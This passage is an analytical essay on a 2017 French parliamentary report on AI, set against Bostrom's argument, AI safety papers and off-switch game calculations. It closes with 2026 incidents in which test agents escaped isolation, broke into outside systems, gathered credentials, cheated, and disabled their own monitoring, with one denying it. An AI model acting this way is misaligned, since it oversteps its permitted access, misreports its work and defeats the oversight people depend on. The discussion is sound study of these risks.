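The French versions of principles 19 and 20 are slightly stronger than the English, but the changes to principles 21, 22 and 23 matter more. The French principle 21 reads more like a description than an obligation. It also translates "expected impact" as *impact supposé*. "Expected impact" has a technical sense, the size of a harm weighted by its probability, which is why an unlikely catastrophe can still deserve a serious effort. The French phrase loses this sense and even hints that somebody made the impact up. In principle 22, the English "recursively" refers to I. J. Good's loop,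 which can be dangerous without going on for ever, while the French describes infinite self-development, which sounds like science fiction. The French principle 23 omits the word "superintelligence", so a French reader could go through all 23 principles without noticing that the signatories thought a rule was needed for something the rapporteurs call a fantasy.

Carelessness explains the differences between the French and English versions of the principles better than bias does. The English version of principle 2 includes the question of how to automate while maintaining people's "resources and purpose". The French version mistranslates this as maintaining human staffing levels, an error that doesn't support any position on superintelligence.

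Even in translation, the last five principles conflict with the rapporteurs' reasoning and policy, though they do not directly contradict their verdict. One can think a superintelligence impossible in the short term and still agree that people should build one only for the common good. But principle 19 is to avoid assumptions about the limits of future AI, and the rapporteurs make one when they write that human intelligence is irreducible to calculation. The signatories of principle 20 think advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth, while proposal 13 is to tell the public that AI is "simply" a set of sciences and technologies for processing information. Principle 21 is to plan for existential risks, and none of the fifteen proposals includes such planning. The closest is the emergency stop in proposal 2, which the rapporteurs justify on ordinary safety grounds.

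The report prints the principles without comment on any of this, so it is unclear whether the rapporteurs accepted the last five, overlooked them or thought them overenthusiastic but harmless. Yann LeCun, their favourite authority on the limits of AI, had spoken at the conference.

### The suspicion of a smokescreen

The rapporteurs generally complain that these initiatives give too much attention to a strong AI that would dominate humanity and might extinguish it. This led to the suspicion, which de Ganay voiced on the day of the vote, that talk of extinction was a smokescreen. The evidence in the report suggests that the rapporteurs were right to give Elon Musk and the technology companies the benefit of the doubt.

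The big companies mostly did not talk about extinction, and the people from Facebook, Google and IBM whom the rapporteurs quote all played the danger down. Musk, an individual with his own companies, did stress it. The Asilomar principles, which he helped to fund, include two on personal data and privacy. The Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon formed in September 2016, also put privacy and fairness on its agenda. Apple joined on 26 January 2017, the day the rapporteurs visited its headquarters, and its head of public affairs told them that Apple could bring privacy to the partnership. Half of the partnership's twelve board seats went to people from outside the six companies, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI.

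It would have been harder to dismiss a broader suspicion that companies may like voluntary principles of every kind, on privacy as much as on extinction, because such principles can delay laws. The rapporteurs come near this when they ask whether the companies wanted to clear themselves (*se dédouaner*), but they do not pursue it. Instead, they prefer charters to strong legal constraints, suggest that companies such as those in the partnership help pay for the national ethics institute, and want to enlist the partnership in educating the public. The last proposal is odd, given that they had wondered whether the partnership was misleading people.

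In any case a motive does not settle whether a risk is real. An insurer profits from the fear of fire, and houses burn.

### The engineers' chapter on superintelligence

The rapporteurs had more confidence in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body with over 400,000 members. Its initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems had just issued a first draft by more than a hundred specialists for public comment. The committee's leader was Raja Chatila, the roboticist who had told the rapporteurs that machines were still far from human intelligence.

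The fourth of the eight chapters in IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) is entirely about the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Its committee expects that future systems could transform the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that unintended behaviour will become more dangerous as systems become more capable. It also argues that safety may be hard to add later, and gives the programming language C as an analogy. C's designers saved memory by choosing a compact way to mark where a piece of text ends, but this left a security hole that attackers still exploit decades later. The committee recommends that organisations set up review boards for projects aiming at very capable systems, with a special review in cases such as a system starting to improve itself rapidly. It also adopts a norm from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*,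 in wording that appeared almost unchanged a few weeks later as Asilomar principle 23. The rapporteurs thus reprinted a sentence of Bostrom's in their reference guide, in a translation that hid its subject.

De Ganay and Gillot summarise the fourth chapter in one paragraph under the title "Safety". They report that more capable systems can become dangerous and that researchers will face complex problems. They mention neither general intelligence nor superintelligence.

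In two other passages of their summary, the rapporteurs move towards their own opinions. They say the engineers complain that alarmist popular works have given AI a bad image by misrepresenting strong AI, which is not a realistic prospect in the short term. In the corresponding passage, the IEEE committee actually complains that the media reduce the subject of robots and jobs to "doom and utopia". The rapporteurs also report that any public policy on AI may slow innovation. The engineers list that worry as a heading, but in the text below they call it "a false concern" that regulation necessarily has this effect. A hurried summariser working from the headings could make the second mistake in good faith. The first is harder to explain, and it matters because it makes the engineers appear to support the case for demystification, when they ask developers to prepare for strong AI.

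### Washington and London

Two official reports from October 2016 show that a government could share the rapporteurs' forecast without wanting to correct the public. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House agreed with experts who thought general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the sensible near-term steps would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: dealing with present problems of safety, security and privacy while investing in longer-term research. It also wanted officials to watch for milestones of progress towards more general AI. In *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, the House of Commons science committee thought it too soon to regulate the whole sector but asked for scrutiny of the ethical and social questions to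 begin at once, under a standing commission on AI. The American position is more robust because it would survive an error about the date, since officials would be watching for signs of progress, whereas a public campaign based on the unlikelihood of strong AI would have to be retracted.

### What French institutions said later

The rapporteurs knew that their judgement might become outdated, so in their conclusion they asked for their proposals to be debated again as new discoveries emerged, and for the balance they had struck to change with circumstances. They wanted OPECST to continue the work in 2017 and 2018.

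The government took up the subject first, in March 2018, when Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy who later chaired OPECST, delivered the report on which President Macron based the national AI strategy. Villani briefly mentioned "existential threats" to humanity as speculation, then discussed the everyday algorithms that choose people's news and purchases. He did not try to reassure readers about such threats, and French policy no longer addressed the long-term question.

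Concern about catastrophic AI risk returned after ChatGPT. In November 2023 France signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm, deliberately or by accident. Signing it did not endorse a forecast of superintelligence, but no French government had signed anything like it before. The tone within France changed less. In March 2024 a government-appointed commission that included LeCun wrote that France should stop demonising AI without idealising it, which is very close to the 2017 report's aim of demystifying AI.

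OPECST published its next general report, *ChatGPT, et après ?*, in November 2024. Its rapporteurs, the deputy Alexandre Sabatou and the senators Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin, wrote it partly with the international AI summit in mind, which Paris was to host in February 2025. Their first recommendation was that the summit stop focusing exclusively on risks and address all aspects of AI. They also wanted the United Nations to take charge of AI governance worldwide, a more ambitious proposal than the international rules de Ganay and Gillot had preferred. Ten days before the summit opened, the government announced a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, whose tasks include studying systemic risks to national security and testing how reliable models are.

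## What alignment researchers argued, and where the two sides part

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the fullest statement of the case that de Ganay and Gillot rejected. Bostrom argues that a machine could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. He does not say when a superintelligence will arrive or suppose that it would hate anyone. Much of the alignment research of the time was about how to build capable machines that would still accept correction.

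### Bostrom's argument

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which does not determine what the ends are. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would understand that its makers had wanted something else, but this would give it no reason to stop.

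Some philosophers object to the orthogonality thesis because they think anyone who truly understands a moral truth is moved by it, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would become good. Even if they are right, engineers might build a machine that plans superbly but lacks this moral understanding. A more practical objection is that the thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely, and engineers do not pick goals at random. Bostrom's argument therefore also depends on the claim that human values are much harder to specify than a count of paperclips.

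His other premise, instrumental convergence, covers both the resistance to shutdown that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described in the paper attached to the 2015 open letter and the pursuit of resources. A machine that aims to cure a disease, win at chess or make paperclips will usually do better with more computing power and money. *Utility indifference*, an article on the alignment website Arbital, explains that to resist shutdown, a machine must choose its actions by their consequences and know enough about the world to see that shutdown would leave its goal less fulfilled.

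Yann LeCun disputes this premise. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, so machines will lack it unless somebody builds it in. This is a good point about instincts, but Bostrom argues that the resistance follows from the machine's goal. LeCun's better reply is that designers would add safeguards to the goal, and only very foolish ones would leave them out. Alignment researchers doubt that anybody knows how to write safeguards that a much more intelligent machine could not get around.

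Bostrom's argument for catastrophe also requires the machine to gain enough power to prevail. He thinks a rapid intelligence explosion could give it that power. He adds that a machine with bad goals would have reason to behave well while it was still weak. This makes the argument hard to test, because good behaviour in the laboratory is then only weak evidence of good goals. The argument also assumes that the machine pursues one goal consistently across very different situations, which no general-purpose system did in 2014.

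### A version without superintelligence

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, mostly at Google and OpenAI, wrote about accidents, in which a system built for a task produces harmful results that its designer didn't expect. They thought that studying these accidents didn't require extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

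They set out five problems, with a cleaning robot as the running example:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight:** the owner cannot check every decision, and the robot has to learn from the few that the owner does check.
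- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but never with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

All five problems were ready for experiments. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a later test in which a simulated agent has to reach its destination without making changes to its surroundings that it cannot undo. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases and finds aspects of those cases that the list misses because it classifies problems by technical fault. De Ganay and Gillot wanted social scientists involved in the ethics of AI, and might well have agreed with this criticism.

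### What the rapporteurs knew of this research

De Ganay and Gillot cite Bostrom's book in a footnote and in their bibliography, but their pages on the singularity contain neither of his premises. Gillot quoted him to OPECST on a point of vocabulary, that people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes useful and common.

The rapporteurs knew that alignment research existed. They report that the Future of Life Institute was supporting 37 projects, and a footnote gives the alignment of AI with human values as an example. They also mention *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and quote Olah, who complained that public discussion of the risks had remained theoretical and speculative and called for practical engineering approaches to safe and reliable AI. His view suited their impatience with speculation. But they leave out the five problems the paper describes, so their readers do not learn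 what the practical work would be.

The rapporteurs' bibliography includes *What to Think About Machines That Think*, a collection of short essays in which Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about giving machines human values. It includes none of the technical papers. The rapporteurs relied on an article in *Le Monde* for one of these, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), and credited the work to Google. Laurent Orseau worked for Google DeepMind, but his co-author was Stuart Armstrong, whom the rapporteurs met in Oxford six months after the article appeared. They quote Armstrong only on how soon strong AI might come.

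The French report similarly confuses MIRI with Russell's new centre at Berkeley, and gives its founding date as 2016. That date was easy to disprove, since *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, cites a technical report that MIRI published in 2013. MIRI (2016) had also announced the paper on interruption and named Armstrong as its research associate. Confusing the two institutions hid a disagreement between Russell, who hoped to make machines safe by leaving them uncertain about what people want, and researchers at MIRI, who doubted that this would be enough.

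### Whether danger needs consciousness or malice

After giving their verdict on superintelligence, de Ganay and Gillot remark that the fantasies concern, in particular, algorithms becoming conscious. The arguments made by Bostrom and by Amodei and Olah do not rely on consciousness. A machine that understood nothing, like John Searle's Chinese room, could still be very capable and do harm.

The rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, had an example of this in their own report. The chapter on security discusses a study that Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had been preparing since 2016 with Thierry Berthier and Olivier Kempf, specialists in cyber defence and strategy. The study describes a hypothetical military crisis in which the AI systems have no will to harm and no understanding of their own activity. The three researchers used only abilities that existed or were already in development. Each human choice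 and each mechanism is harmless by itself, but together they become dangerous. The rapporteurs take this danger seriously and ask for research on loss of control.

So the rapporteurs accepted that AI could be dangerous without malice, as long as the setting was near and concrete. But in Ganascia's scenario nothing resists the people trying to end the crisis, whereas Bostrom expects a capable machine to resist correction because being corrected would interfere with its goal.

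### What follows from a possibility without a date

In their conclusion, the rapporteurs apply the word "fantasy" to the medium term as well as the short term, again without defining either period. Two surveys of experts were available to them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013. Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled fellows of the main American AI association in 2016 because he distrusted Bostrom's figures. Grace and colleagues published another survey in May 2017, two months after OPECST's vote. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019, and Grace led a much larger one in 2023.

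| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 people in four groups | a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical human | even odds by 2040–2050, then superintelligence in less than 30 years |
| Etzioni | 80 fellows | superintelligence as Bostrom defines it | within 10 years: none; 10 to 25 years: 7.5%; later: 67.5%; never: 25% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2017 | 352 machine learning researchers | machines better and cheaper than people at every task | even odds within 45 years |
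| *Forecasting AI Progress* | AI and machine learning researchers | machines able to do almost every human task | even odds by 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | as in their 2017 paper | even odds by 2047 |

These dates are uncertain. Most of the people contacted for Müller and Bostrom's survey, Etzioni's survey and Grace's first survey did not reply. Respondents to Grace's first survey also gave a much later date, about 120 years away, when asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, although the two are nearly the same. The rapporteurs were right that nobody could demonstrate that any date was correct.

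Etzioni concluded from his poll that the experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that he had asked when it would come, not whether it was dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll. Bostrom, too, thought the respondents to his own survey put too little weight on late dates. The best-known people on the worried side therefore agreed with de Ganay and Gillot that a superintelligence was probably not imminent, and the two sides disagreed mainly about whether to prepare early.

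Alignment researchers argued for preparing early because nobody knew when such a machine would arrive or how long a solution would take. If the work takes thirty years and the machine arrives in twenty-five, waiting for clear signs means starting too late. The opposing view is that nobody can do useful work on a machine whose design is unknown. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

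Later experience supports both views to some extent. In June 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, which included Amodei, trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed the better behaviour. This technique later helped turn language models into usable assistants such as ChatGPT. But MIRI announced in 2020 that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Early work was most useful when researchers could test it on existing systems, as *Concrete Problems* had recommended.

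### Whether anybody can stop the machine

The two sides were close on emergency stops. In proposal 2, de Ganay and Gillot say that AI systems must have real or virtual "red buttons" that can deactivate them. They admit that this may be difficult, because a sudden stop can have serious and unpredictable consequences, and an operator may have to choose quickly between two kinds of harm. At the meeting of 14 March, OPECST's president, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, wanted every such machine to stay under human control and asked for the conclusion to repeat this. Gillot agreed, but the printed conclusion does not include it.

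Raja Chatila told the rapporteurs that the red button is a good thing but comes too late. He wanted people to observe a system's state constantly and detect any deviation before it caused trouble, especially in systems such as a large city's electricity supply.

An off button or an observer is of little use if the machine learns to evade it. Orseau and Armstrong studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Suppose a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors, but its owner switches it off and takes it inside whenever it rains. Because the robot loses reward each time, it may learn to stay indoors, or even to disable the button.

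Whether this happens depends on the learning method. An agent that uses Q-learning judges an action by the best that it could do next, so a forced stop does not count against going outside. One that uses Sarsa, a related method, judges by what actually happened next and can wrongly learn to avoid going outside, but Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes this. Yudkowsky (2017) explains in *Interruptibility* that the requirement is only that the agent not learn to avoid interruptions by experiencing them. A more capable agent might foresee an interruption without having experienced one.

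Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, dealt with foresight in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the game, a robot can act at once without consulting its owner, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the owner can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what the owner wants, but it is uncertain what that is.

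Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, an owner who knows which case it is will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The robot therefore does best by waiting and leaving the owner able to switch it off.

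This result depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting, and if the owner wrongly stops it one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9. For the uncertain robot, waiting is still worth 6.8 if the owner errs one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad, and it beats acting until the owner errs one time in three. But the robot's uncertainty shrinks as it learns. If the owner errs one time in ten, the robot will bypass the switch once it is about 95 per cent sure that the action is good.

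That may be harmless if the robot's confidence is justified. But if its designers gave it a mistaken picture of what people want, it will be confident and wrong, and the switch will fail just when the owner needs it. This was the main doubt at MIRI.

Later work made the game more realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves it for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot may know things the owner does not, and avoiding shutdown is then sometimes its best choice, even when the owner is perfectly rational.

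The game can also include the rapporteurs' own caveat. If pressing the switch does damage worth 5, waiting for a well-informed owner is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, which is still better than acting at once. If the damage is 20, as bad as the action itself, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once, so the switch adds nothing. In Chatila's example of the electricity supply, the damage could be close to that level.

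### The agents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks with reduced safeguards. Agents meant to work in isolation communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls this a "warning shot" and names cheating as a primary cause, together with a failure to give up on seemingly impossible tasks. Most of the agents already had the right answer but carried on because they wrongly believed the scoring also checked how they had found it.

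Anthropic (2026) disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic at first thought these cases were closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it found two kinds of misalignment: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to evade oversight.

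Neither company needs consciousness or malice to explain what happened. The behaviour resembles that of the cleaning robot that covers up the mess, on a much larger scale. It also gives some support to Bostrom's premises. OpenAI reports that some agents abandoned their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might help the group, which is a small example of instrumental convergence. Recognising that an attack was unauthorised was not enough to stop one agent, which paused but went ahead when another agent told it to.

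But other agents refused to join in. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make such break-ins over a hundred times less likely. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on the setting, not just on capability.

The extent to which these cases show instrumental convergence is disputed. OpenAI has also described a model that took unwanted actions without permission while pursuing a user's goal, and reported that training it to remember instructions over long tasks helped. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz welcomed the remedy but saw the behavior as an early form of instrumental convergence, and therefore as a deeper problem than forgetting instructions.

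The incidents strengthen the case for early preparation, because problems that researchers listed in 2016 caused real break-ins ten years later without any superintelligence. They do not show when a superintelligence will arrive, or that one would try to seize power. The agents were pursuing narrow tasks that people had set, while Bostrom's argument concerns a machine with a lasting goal and the ability to defeat everyone who opposes it.

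They also support Chatila's remark about the red button. One OpenAI team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the company did not begin stopping the test runs until 19 July. The people who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI's system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

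Constant observation can also fail. When Anthropic tried new monitors on its incidents, they missed the worst one because the model's reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026) reported that the company had no satisfying explanation. Chatila's advice therefore has the same problem as the red button, since it works only if the machine does not interfere with the monitor.
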